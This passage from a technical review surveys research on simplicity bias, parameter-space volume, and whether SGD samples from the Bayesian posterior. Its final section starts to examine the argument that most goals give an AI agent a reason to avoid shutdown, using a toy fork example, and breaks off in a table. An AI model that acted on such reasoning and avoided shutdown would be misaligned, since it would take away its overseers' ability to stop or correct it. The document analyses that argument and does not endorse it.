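Each weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer. For weak signals, tanh returns almost exactly its input, so a layer multiplies a small difference between two inputs by about σ_w. Such differences shrink from layer to layer when σ_w is below 1 (the ordered regime) and grow when it is above 1 (the chaotic regime described earlier). According to the *Supplementary Information* to the paper, the border lies at exactly σ_w = 1 when all biases start at zero. This holds for very wide networks, and a small network with few layers would probably change more gradually between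 the regimes.

The bias vanishes in the chaotic limit. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier draft of the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) leave open how quickly the bias fades as networks approach that limit, so they had to measure it.

They used the seven-bit functions again, with a network of ten layers and 40 units per hidden layer. They drew 10⁸ parameter settings, with σ_w ranging from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, P(f) looked much like that of a ReLU network. As σ_w rose, probability fell less steeply as Lempel-Ziv complexity increased.

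They then trained the networks on each target function, using 64 of the 128 inputs for training and the other 64 for testing. For each target, they started training from 1,000 random initialisations and stopped each run as soon as the network had every training label right. The optimiser was a variant of SGD that Valle Pérez and colleagues had used before.

The σ_w = 8 networks made far more test errors than the σ_w = 1 networks on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex targets. At σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while at σ_w = 8 the networks typically learned functions more complex than the target.

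### A preference of 10²⁵ that is too weak

The σ_w = 8 prior is still strongly biased. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. Since the average probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, each of these simplest functions has a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Such a function would almost never appear in 10⁸ draws, so the 10²⁵ figure is an estimate rather than a count.

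As in the earlier toy model, the outcome depends on whether this preference outweighs the increase in the number of functions with complexity. At σ_w = 1 the two roughly cancel, and the measured P(K) is nearly flat. At σ_w = 8 the preference is too weak, and P(K) is much higher for complex functions despite the factor of 10²⁵.

A rough calculation, made for this reference, shows what this does to learning. A factor of 10²⁵ is about 2⁸³. Spread over the 128 bits of a typical table, it corresponds to a slope of about a = 0.65 in P(f) ∝ 2^(−aK). Take a very simple target, and consider the functions that agree with it on all 64 training inputs but differ on d of the 64 unseen ones. One can describe such a function by describing the target and listing the d exceptions. The list takes log₂ C(128, d) bits, where C(128, d) is the number of ways to choose d inputs from 128. There are C(64, d) functions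 of this kind, so their combined weight, relative to that of the target, is

C(64, d) / C(128, d)ᵃ

| Slope a | Posterior probability of the target | Expected errors on the 64 unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform measure) | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 32 |
| 0.65 | 0.1% | 12 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

At slope 1, each added exception lowers a function's probability by a larger factor than it raises the number of functions with that many exceptions. At slope 0.65, the number grows by the larger factor up to about a dozen exceptions, so the learner usually ends with a more complicated version of the target that is wrong on many unseen inputs. The σ_w = 8 networks erred in the same direction. The exact figures mean little, because real tables can have shorter descriptions than a list of exceptions and Lempel-Ziv complexity is on a different scale.

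If the target is a random table, the slope hardly matters. Such a target already needs about 128 bits, so changing some of its outputs does not make it more complex. A simpler function may fit the 64 training labels, but those labels carry no information about the other 64 outputs. The expected number of errors is therefore about 32 for any slope, which is why the two networks differed so little on the most complex targets.

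The σ_w = 1 network does well on simple targets, so by the no-free-lunch theorems it must do worse than chance on some others. Complex targets are so numerous that doing very slightly worse than chance on each would be enough. The shortfall can also be large on a single function. The 2023 draft reports that networks can do worse than chance on parity.

### Predicting the trained network from the untrained one

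P(K) describes a network that has seen no data. To predict what training will produce, Mingard and colleagues multiply it by a term that depends only on the target:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε(K))ᵐ⟩

Here ε is the fraction of all 128 inputs on which a function disagrees with the target, so (1 − ε)ᵐ is roughly the chance that the function fits m random training examples. The left-hand side is an average over training sets of size m. At each complexity, the brackets denote an average over only the five functions with the fewest errors, because functions with many errors almost never fit the training set. To find these five, Mingard and colleagues considered every function with up to five errors and a sample of the others.

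The term (1 − ε)ᵐ peaks near the complexity of the target, and the peak sharpens as the training set grows. Multiplying by the flat prior of the σ_w = 1 network leaves the peak about where it was. Multiplying by the σ_w = 8 prior shifts it towards complex functions, and a small training set is not enough to prevent this.

They compared this prediction with the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks computed, for three targets and several training set sizes. The prediction followed the main trends for both values of σ_w. Averaging over one function or 50 functions instead of five made little difference.

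This is more persuasive than the difference in test error alone, because the prediction used no trained network and the same data term, combined with two different priors, accounts for two different outcomes. The formula is crude, though, because it treats the training examples as independent draws when they are 64 distinct inputs. A function with eight errors has a 1.6% chance of fitting 64 independent draws, but a 0.3% chance of fitting 64 distinct inputs.

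It remains somewhat unclear how closely the predicted and observed histograms match. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one anonymous referee asked twice for a statistical test of whether they differ. The published version includes measures of their similarity in its supplement, but its main text claims only that the approximation captures the "dominant trends". Agreement about complexity is also a weaker result than agreement about functions, since two learners can favour equally complex functions that make different predictions. Finding out whether they favour the same functions requires comparing P_SGD(f|S) with P_B(f|S) for individual functions, which a histogram of complexities cannot do.

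### A hard limit on complexity

A standard remedy for overfitting in classical statistics is to forbid complicated models. Mingard and colleagues tried this with 100 training labels by discarding every function above a complexity limit, K_M.

When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training set. All of them had their lowest test error when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of the uniform learner grew in a straight line. A textbook bound has the same shape. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is at most

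(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |H| is the number of allowed functions. That number roughly doubles with each bit, so with 100 labels each extra bit adds ln 2/100, or 0.7 percentage points.

The error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed as the complexity limit rose, because none of the functions it produced in 10⁴ samples had a complexity above about 70. The σ_w = 8 network produced none below about 70. A sufficiently strong prior toward simplicity therefore has the same effect as a complexity limit, but does not require knowing the target's complexity in advance.

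### Handwritten digits and photographs

For images, Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks with hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They varied σ_w and the number of layers, since adding layers also takes a network deeper into the chaotic regime. Test error rose with both, and a side effect of large weights is less likely to explain both increases.

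They estimated the prior for ten-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images at σ_w = 1 and 2, from 20,000 draws. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, as in the earlier experiment on photographs. Doubling σ_w greatly raised the probability of complex labellings. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had with Boolean functions.

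The evidence here is weaker than for the seven-bit Boolean functions. The system is too large for the researchers to calculate the data term, so they could not predict the outcome of training and rely on the resemblance to the Boolean results. A flat prior over the critical sample ratio would not mean much either, because nobody has counted the labellings at each value.

One referee called the seven-bit network "extremely unrealistic" and the image results too preliminary. Mingard and colleagues replied that the network can express all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, which is the puzzle they want to explain. They compared it to the Ising model, a deliberately simplified model of magnetism from which physicists have learned a great deal. This seems a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not show that the result holds for much larger networks and data sets.

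Another referee doubted that the question was still open, since existing theory describes very wide networks through their kernels and can calculate their test error. In the published paper, Mingard and colleagues answer that these calculations show how well a kernel must match the task, but not why the kernels of neural networks match real tasks so often. Their explanation leaves a similar gap, because it depends on real tasks being simple and doesn't explain why they are.

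### Does σ_w change the prior or the training?

The initial weights determine the prior, but they are also where SGD starts. Large weights push tanh units onto the flat parts of their curve, where gradients are small. Such weights may also let SGD fit the labels without changing the network's internal features much. The σ_w = 8 networks might therefore generalise badly because SGD works badly from that starting point, rather than because of their prior.

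Mingard and colleagues reply with a calculation that involves no training. With squared-error loss, the Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network can be computed exactly from its Gaussian process. For a similar seven-bit set-up, this posterior closely matched what SGD found with their much smaller network. A Gaussian process has no vanishing gradients or changing internal features, so neither is needed to produce this result. The prediction from P(K) supports the same conclusion, because it also leaves out the optimiser and is still about right for the σ_w = 8 network. Their experiments with other optimisers, losses and activations, and with σ_w far below 1, gave broadly similar results.

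This is a good answer for Boolean functions, but they report no such check for images, so the training dynamics could account for part of the rise in error there.

Mingard and colleagues add in the *Supplementary Information* that anyone who credits SGD with generalisation itself should be able to name another method that fits the data equally well but generalises much worse. Alexander and colleagues' theorem provides an example, because Guess and Check fails in wide matrix products where gradient descent succeeds, but it concerns matrix recovery, not classification. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD matters for fine-tuning. They cite gains of up to 5% from smaller batches, and treat these as improvements on a network that already generalises.

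Even if the dynamics play no part, the intervention has two limits. Raising σ_w makes the outputs on similar inputs less alike, which increases sensitivity, evens out the numbers of 0s and 1s, and increases Lempel-Ziv complexity. The experiment therefore shows that the prior matters, but not which description of the prior is right. Mingard and colleagues also could not strengthen the bias significantly, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

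### Tasks that suit a different bias

A stronger simplicity bias does not always help, and image classification may suit the usual bias better than most tasks do. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues let an algorithm design the activation function for each task. The activation is a chain of straight segments through about 50 adjustable points, so it can be smooth, jagged or periodic. An inner loop trains a network with the current activation, and an outer loop adjusts the points to improve performance on held-out data. Each round uses new random weights and a new split of the data, which keeps the activation from suiting only one network.

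The measure of complexity was total variation, the amount by which a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples, averaged over many such lines. The search optimized only accuracy.

| Task | Result with a learned activation |
|---|---|
| Classifying images (four data sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10) | Very little gain over ReLU; a search that starts from ReLU ends near GELU |
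| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Clear gain, with more complex functions |
| 16 data sets in table form | Closes the gap to decision trees, which generally beat ReLU networks |
| Arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks | Faster learning, higher accuracy or both; about ten times faster on modular addition |

The first two rows use the same images and categories and differ only in the form of the answer. A network that must output the digit as a number has to jump between values when the image changes from one digit to another, and a prior that favours smooth functions makes this harder. The best level of complexity also varied among the tabular data sets. For some, low complexity was best, and ReLU did quite well on those.

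One activation function tuned on all 22 algorithmic tasks together reached an average score of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The score reflects accuracy on the hard tasks and speed on the easy ones. So the gains don't come only from fitting a separate activation function to each data set.

Another experiment used images that each contained an MNIST digit beside a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which predicted the label during training. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph predicted the label, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. An activation tuned for the photographs made the network rely more on them. Teney, Jiang and colleagues conclude that SGD does not make such shortcuts inevitable. Their training curves qualify this conclusion somewhat, because with enough further training the network again relied mainly on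 the digits. Gradient descent's own bias towards simple features may contribute to this, alongside the architecture.

They also examined the parameter settings around networks trained on one electricity data set. Random changes to the parameters of the most accurate network produced much more complex functions than the same changes to less accurate networks. Complex functions seem to fill more of the nearby parameter space in the most accurate network's architecture, which is consistent with a volume-based explanation.

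However, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations reached different accuracies at the same complexity, so complexity does not explain the whole difference between activations. All the networks were small and fully connected, and Teney, Jiang and colleagues leave open whether state-of-the-art architectures would benefit.

These results fit those of Mingard and colleagues, because both groups find that a network generalises when its prior suits the target. Accuracy fell when Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias on tasks that suit it, whereas Teney, Jiang and colleagues used tasks that don't suit the bias and improved accuracy by letting it change.

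### How much data a complex feature needs

The size of the training set can also affect whether a simplicity bias helps. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as if it selected the model that gives the shortest description of the training labels. This description uses L bits to specify the model and h bits per label to correct its predictions, so its total length for N labels is L + Nh. If L is the negative logarithm of the model's prior probability, the shortest description belongs to the model with the largest product of prior and likelihood, so this approach is close to the Bayesian picture with noisy labels.

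A complex model that predicts better overtakes a simple one when

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (h_simple − h_complex)

Suppose the complex model needs 1,000 more bits than the simpler one but saves 0.2 bits per label. The simpler model is then preferred until there are 5,000 labels, even though it predicts less well, and the complex model is preferred after that.

Marty and colleagues tested this on altered MNIST images, where the network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark in the last column of pixels also predicted the label. They could adjust how reliable each clue was, and they made the watermark harder to learn by drawing it from a larger set of patterns. As the training set grew, networks shifted from using colour to using shape in one version of the task, and from shape to the watermark in another. Across all configurations,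 the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, although the theory predicts an abrupt change.

The second version shows that collecting more data can make a network less robust. Shape is the clue that still works when colours and watermarks change, and networks relied on it most at intermediate amounts of data. With too few examples, a simplicity bias can favour an unreliable shortcut, and with a great many, it no longer stops the network from using an unreliable but complex clue.

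The high correlation is less informative about P(f) than it looks. To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on one clue at a time and summed each network's excess loss until it had learned the clue. A clue counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each clue alone predicts which clue they use when several are available. This is a real prediction, but the measure of simplicity reflects both the prior and gradient descent, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

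## Experiments on random networks that fit the training data

Changing the spread of the initial weights alters both the prior and the point from which SGD starts, so it cannot fully separate their effects. Guess and Check can separate them because it uses no gradients. If trained networks classify new images better than the random networks that Guess and Check accepts, training must have contributed to the difference.

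### A tie that depended on the initial weights

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues compared random networks that fit the training data with networks trained by SGD, and reported that the two generalise similarly. They proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this: among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. If so, the architecture would be the main cause of generalisation, and any bias of SGD would be secondary.

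Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks with similar losses. They divided each network's outputs by a measure of the size of its weights before calculating the loss, because otherwise scaling up the weights could bring the loss of a network that fits the training data arbitrarily close to zero. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network without biases only scales up its outputs, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls as the output for the correct class grows.

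In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein re-examined the result. Their main example is LeNet, a small convolutional network, which they used to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s with 16 training images. They collected 2,000 networks that fit all 16 images using SGD and another 2,000 using Guess and Check. When they drew every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images and Guess and Check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the usual scheme, which gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%.

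The initial weights, between −1 and 1, are unusually large, so the network's outputs are large too. Once all 16 images are on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, the loss and its gradients are nearly zero. SGD then stops while some images are still close to the boundary. With smaller initial weights, the gradients take longer to vanish, and SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from the images.

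Smaller initial weights do not help Guess and Check, because rescaling a whole layer does not change any classification. The posterior over functions is therefore the same for both initializations, but SGD's error rate falls from 16.4% to 3.7% with the smaller weights. At most one of these two versions of SGD can match the posterior, and if either does, it is the one with the unusual initialization.

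Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had accepted. Almost all of these networks improved and ended up much like networks trained from an ordinary initialization. Better solutions therefore exist among the networks that fit the training data, but they fill so little of the volume that random sampling rarely produces them.

### Width and depth

To see what extra parameters do, Peleg and Hein varied the size of LeNet, a small ResNet (a network with residual connections) and a fully connected network. The tasks were distinguishing 0s from 7s in MNIST and birds from ships in CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images. For each setting, they found 100 networks per method that fit the training data, and they repeated this with four different training sets.

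Wider networks generalised better after training with SGD, but width hardly changed the accuracy of random networks that fit the training set. It also did not change the probability that a random network fits the training set. The benefit of width in these tests therefore came from SGD, which found solutions that placed the training images further from the decision boundary.

Chiang and colleagues concluded that widening a network enlarges the volume of good solutions. Peleg and Hein attribute this finding to how that study normalised the loss, which makes loss values incomparable across widths. Their own normalisation divides by the steepest rate at which the output changes with the image, so that the result approximates the distance to the decision boundary. At a fixed value of this loss, the accuracy of random networks fell as width increased. The plain average accuracy is safer evidence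 because it needs no normalisation.

Depth, by contrast, made random fitting networks do worse with each added layer, while SGD either did worse or stayed level. Because the two methods showed similar trends, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. (The depth theorem for matrix recovery suggests the opposite effect, but it concerns a different task.) Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training set at random, which they interpret as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. The earlier theorems suggest another explanation, which is that added ReLU layers push random networks towards constant functions, and these can't fit a training set with two classes.

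Peleg and Hein expect depth to help when there is enough data, but they could not check this for random networks because Guess and Check would need too many draws. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

### Volumes from simulated physics

Physicists have long had methods for estimating the volume of regions too small to find by random sampling, and they call the logarithm of that volume entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to a small, fully connected network that classified points on a spiral. Among the parameter settings with zero training error, those occupying the most volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

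Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this approach to four tasks. They treated the network's parameters as particles and simulated how they move under forces, a method called molecular dynamics, to estimate the volume of parameter space that has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the typical network generally did better on the test data than networks trained with SGD, which they call the high-entropy advantage.

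This claim is stronger than that of Chiang and colleagues, who found only similar performance. In one example, however, the advantage faded as the network grew and was gone at a width of 1,000. The comparison at that width was with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), describes the advantage as "more pronounced in narrower neural networks".

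The dependence on width is more consistent with Peleg and Hein's results than the headline result suggests. In their tests, SGD lost accuracy as networks became narrower, while random networks that fit the training data did not. Any advantage of random networks at small widths may therefore come from SGD performing poorly in small networks. The MNIST test of Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images and a network with 362 parameters, far from the heavily overparameterised setting in which generalisation is puzzling.

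### Counting networks with a random walk

Pakman and colleagues wanted to test whether the amount of training data explains the conflict between these results, but this required larger training sets than Guess and Check can handle. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 so they could measure volume by counting networks. Their base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and a total of 75,958 weights. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. They wanted to find the value of Q that maximizes g among networks that classify every training image correctly.

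The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk through the networks. It starts with the guess that g = 1 everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few weights at random, typically three to nine, and calculate the new scores A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of scores by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718.
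4. Once the walk has visited all pairs of scores about equally often, replace f with √f and start the tally of visits again.

The walk stops when ln f is below 2⁻¹⁷. By then each visit changes an estimate by less than one part in 100,000.

If one network in a million has a certain pair of scores, an unweighted random walk would spend a millionth of its time among such networks. The acceptance rule lets the walk enter this rare group freely but makes it hard to leave. If the estimate g is correct, this offsets the group's rarity, and the walk spends equal time on every pair of scores. If the estimate for a common pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate.

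To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in overlapping ranges of scores and exchanged networks between them. They considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-percentage-point window around the peak. They located the peak by trial and error, so they could have missed a second peak outside the window. The longest run still took 645 hours.

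### A gap that narrows

Within each window, g fell steeply on both sides of its peak, so a random network that fits the training set would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the accuracy at the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of networks trained using gradients. Gradients can't directly change a weight that must be +1 or −1, so the researchers updated a real-valued copy of each weight and used only the copy's sign in the network. The figures below are for the base network and full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The last column, calculated here, divides the error rate of random networks by that of trained ones.

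| Data set and training images | Random networks | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

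Guessing would give 10% accuracy on MNIST. Random networks that fit 30 training images, found without using gradients, achieve 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing, and those that fit 600 images achieve 83%. So the prior accounts for most of the generalisation with 600 images.

It is less clear whether the two methods are converging. A gap in percentage points has to shrink eventually if both accuracies approach 100%, so a shrinking gap alone does not show convergence. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of the error rates rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST for all three architectures that Pakman and colleagues tested. The other two architectures were a deeper network with a second convolutional layer and a wider one with 128 hidden units.

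Every gap narrowed between 30 and 300 images, for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD with small batches. Between 300 and 600 images, four of the twelve gaps widened. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points, was for the deeper network on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent. Accuracy there varied by four to six points between training runs, so the increase may be noise. Pakman and colleagues therefore claim only that the advantage of gradient training "generally" diminishes.

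The gap also depends on the training method. For the base network with 600 MNIST images, SGD reached only 81.7%, which would make the gap 6.7 points instead of 13.5. Full-batch gradient descent has no randomness from small batches, so that randomness cannot explain gradient training's advantage here.

Wider random networks did slightly better than the base network in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, whereas Peleg and Hein had found that width had almost no effect. The effect of depth was mixed. Pakman and colleagues attributed both differences to the particular networks and data sets.

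They conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. This explains why Peleg and Hein, with at most 32 images, found a large gap. It explains the results of Yang and colleagues less well, because they used 250 MNIST images, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues still found that gradient descent did much better. The number of parameters per image seems a better explanation. It was about 1.4 in that MNIST test and at least 126 in the binary networks. A proper test would need to vary network size and data size separately over a wide range. Binary weights also have a different prior from the Gaussian weights of ordinary networks, so the gaps may not appear in ordinary networks.

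### The volume around one trained network

Two other groups that write about the volume hypothesis start from a trained network and estimate how far its parameters can move before its behaviour changes. This gives the volume of one region, while the hypothesis as Pakman and colleagues define it concerns the total volume of all regions that generalise well. A region of volume 100 is smaller than 1,000 regions of volume 1 combined, and swapping hidden units alone creates a great many copies of every region.

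*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines a region around the trained parameters where the network's output probabilities stay close to the original ones. The region extends in a straight line in every direction until the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, reaches 0.01 nats. The paper weights the region by the distribution of the initial parameters, so its volume is the probability that a random initialization falls inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the paper estimates this probability at about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million.

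The estimate is a lower bound, probably a very loose one. In n dimensions, a direction's contribution grows as the nth power of the distance to the edge. For Scherlis and Belrose's smallest network, with 4,810 parameters, a direction with an edge 1% further away contributes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much. A few rare directions can therefore hold almost all the volume, and random sampling will miss them. Scherlis and Belrose partly corrected for this by sampling flatter directions more often, which raised their estimates a lot.

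Pythia's 31 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take up about a billion bits. Coin flips would reproduce them exactly with a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power 300 million, which is higher than the estimated probability of the whole region around them. Either the estimate is far too low, or training moved the parameters to values that are very improbable at initialisation, or both.

Comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of a 3.4-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10. Both learned the ordinary training images, but one was "poisoned": its training also rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller region of parameter space. Its region was the larger of the two for much of training and became the smaller only at around 30,000 steps, when the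 poisoned network began to overfit.

These results support a link between volume and generalisation, but not the claim that training samples from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose consider that claim "likely false for real-world neural networks". They suggest a weaker version. Let A and B be two sets of parameter settings that both fit the training data. Then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [D(A) / D(B)]

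P is the probability that training ends in a set, and V is the set's probability under the initial distribution. D is the average factor by which training raises or lowers the probability density inside the set. If training sampled from the posterior, the density term would be zero. The weaker version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term.

Scherlis and Belrose do not calculate the two terms for any such pair of sets, but the results of Pakman and colleagues show which is larger in one case. Let A contain the binary networks that fit 600 MNIST images and have a test accuracy near 88.5%, and let B contain those with an accuracy near 75%. Random sampling nearly always ends in B, so the volume term is strongly negative. Gradient descent typically ends in A, so the density term must be positive and larger in magnitude. The weaker hypothesis therefore fails for these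 sets. It could still hold when B contains networks that generalise very badly, such as the poisoned ones.

### Good solutions that are too small to find

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, use a similar estimate to ask why networks need a lot of data. A minimum is a parameter setting with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. It is flat if the loss stays low for some distance around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. According to a long-standing hypothesis, flat minima generalise better.

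Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of a data set, then used the same small training set to measure the region around each network, which extends as far as the loss on that set stays below 0.1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the small set always had larger regions than networks trained on more data, but generalised much worse. A fully connected network reached 67.5% test accuracy when trained on 60 MNIST images (0.1% of the training set) and 97.7% when trained on all 60,000. The better network also fits the 60 images, but training on those images alone never produces it, presumably because its region is much smaller.

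A network trained on 60 images makes mistakes on new ones, so its region shrank rapidly and then vanished as Fan and colleagues added images to the training set. The regions of the better networks shrank less and were eventually the largest left. For a data set of size D, the greatest distance from the trained network to the edge of its region was roughly proportional to D^α. The third column, calculated from α, gives the fraction of this distance that remains when the data set grows a thousandfold.

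| Network and data | α | Distance left after 1,000 times more data | Test accuracy with 0.1% and 100% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.085 | 55% | 70.5%, 99.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.184 | 28% | 67.5%, 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.234 | 20% | 23.0%, 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.339 | 10% | 19.7%, 52.8% |

On each data set, the architecture that generalised better had the smaller loss of distance. We would expect this if the prior suited the data, because a network that already predicts the new labels correctly does not have to change much to fit them.

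Sharpness does not guarantee good generalisation either. Adding wrongly labelled images shrank the regions even more than adding correctly labelled ones, and the resulting networks generalised poorly. With a fixed training set, methods that find flatter minima still improved accuracy modestly. Flatness therefore helps to choose among the solutions that training can reach with given data, but it does not identify the best solutions overall.

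The pattern did not hold for two tasks, classifying points on a spiral and doing arithmetic modulo 97. With enough data, the trained network's region was sometimes smaller than those of networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together be larger than a few large ones. This is possible, but their method cannot confirm it because it doesn't count regions.

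Modular arithmetic also shows grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted the training set. Fan and colleagues trained for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500. The training loss hardly changed, while the volume of the region fell steadily and test accuracy rose. They consider this consistent with the volume hypothesis, since training reached the larger regions first. But it is harder to reconcile with any version in which training samples by volume, because such a sampler would move steadily from large regions to smaller ones only if the small ones were far more numerous.

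A later study of modular arithmetic, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), sampled high-entropy networks and compared them with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Both kinds generalised, but after memorising new noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. Two methods can therefore produce networks that have the same test accuracy but differ in other ways.

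### Whether SGD can still match the posterior

Mingard and colleagues found in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that SGD and the Bayesian posterior give individual functions similar probabilities on a logarithmic scale. The gaps above seem to contradict this, but several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

One difference is network width, since Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior from the limit of infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation does not apply to practical networks. If width explained the different results, the gap between random and trained networks should close as both get wider. Peleg and Hein found that it grew, because SGD improved with width and random networks did not. Yang and colleagues also found that trained networks improved relative to random ones as width increased. In the binary networks with 600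 images, doubling the hidden layer narrowed the gap to full-batch gradient descent on MNIST from 13.5 to 11.9 points and widened it on Fashion-MNIST from 9.1 to 11.5. Much wider networks might behave differently, but these experiments don't suggest that the gap closes with width.

Data size is a more promising explanation, since Mingard and colleagues mostly used thousands of training examples. When the training set for the base binary network on MNIST grew from 300 to 600 images, the error of random networks fell by a quarter and that of gradient descent by nearly a third. If every further doubling did the same, the errors at 10,000 images would be about 8% and 2.5%. This extrapolation is rough because it rests on only two data points, but it shows how a gap of 13.5 percentage points could shrink to about five without the two methods agreeing any better in relative terms.

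The comparison also depends on when training stops. Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped as soon as there were no training errors, whereas Peleg and Hein always trained for 60 passes. After a single pass, SGD's normalised losses were similar to those of random fitting networks, so much of the increase in distance from the boundary came later. SGD still had higher accuracy than random networks with the same normalised loss. Early stopping therefore removes only part of the difference between the methods.

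The last difference is between log-probability and accuracy. Suppose that, on 100 test images, a draw from the posterior misclassifies each image independently with probability 5%, while SGD misclassifies each with probability 3%. A function is then a particular pattern of right and wrong answers.

| Errors in the function | Probability under the posterior | Probability under SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻² |
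| 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The probabilities range over about 15 orders of magnitude, and the two methods never differ by more than a factor of about 25. On a logarithmic plot, all the functions lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.2, close to perfect agreement, although the posterior makes two-thirds more errors than SGD. Counting trained networks would show even less of this difference, because only functions with at most two errors have a posterior probability above one in a million, and together they make up 12% of the posterior.

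A gap as large as the one Peleg and Hein found would be easier to notice. With their error rates of 17.2% and 3.7%, the same calculation gives a slope of 2.1, so the points would lie far from the diagonal even though the correlation would still be perfect. All the gaps reported here are therefore compatible with a strong correlation between log-probabilities, but not all are compatible with the two distributions being nearly equal. On a few dozen images, properly initialised SGD does not sample from the posterior even approximately. On thousands of images, the two distributions could look alike on a logarithmic plot even if SGD made noticeably fewer mistakes.

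## Arguments about AI agents that rest on a choice of measure

Some arguments about future AI agents rely on counting. One is that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, so a trained agent will probably avoid it. "Most" is meaningful only once it is clear what is being counted and how much weight each item gets. For classifiers, weighting every function equally would give chance-level test accuracy, but real networks do far better. With agents there are more things to count, including reward functions, policies, programs and parameter settings.

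### A fork with three endings

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

In an example constructed for this reference, an agent starts at a fork. Going left immediately ends the episode in L, which we can think of as shutdown. Going right leads to a second choice, between endings R₁ and R₂. How likely is the agent to go right?

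| What we draw at random | Chance of going right |
|---|---|
| Independent rewards for the three endings, from one continuous distribution; the agent heads for the best | 2/3 |
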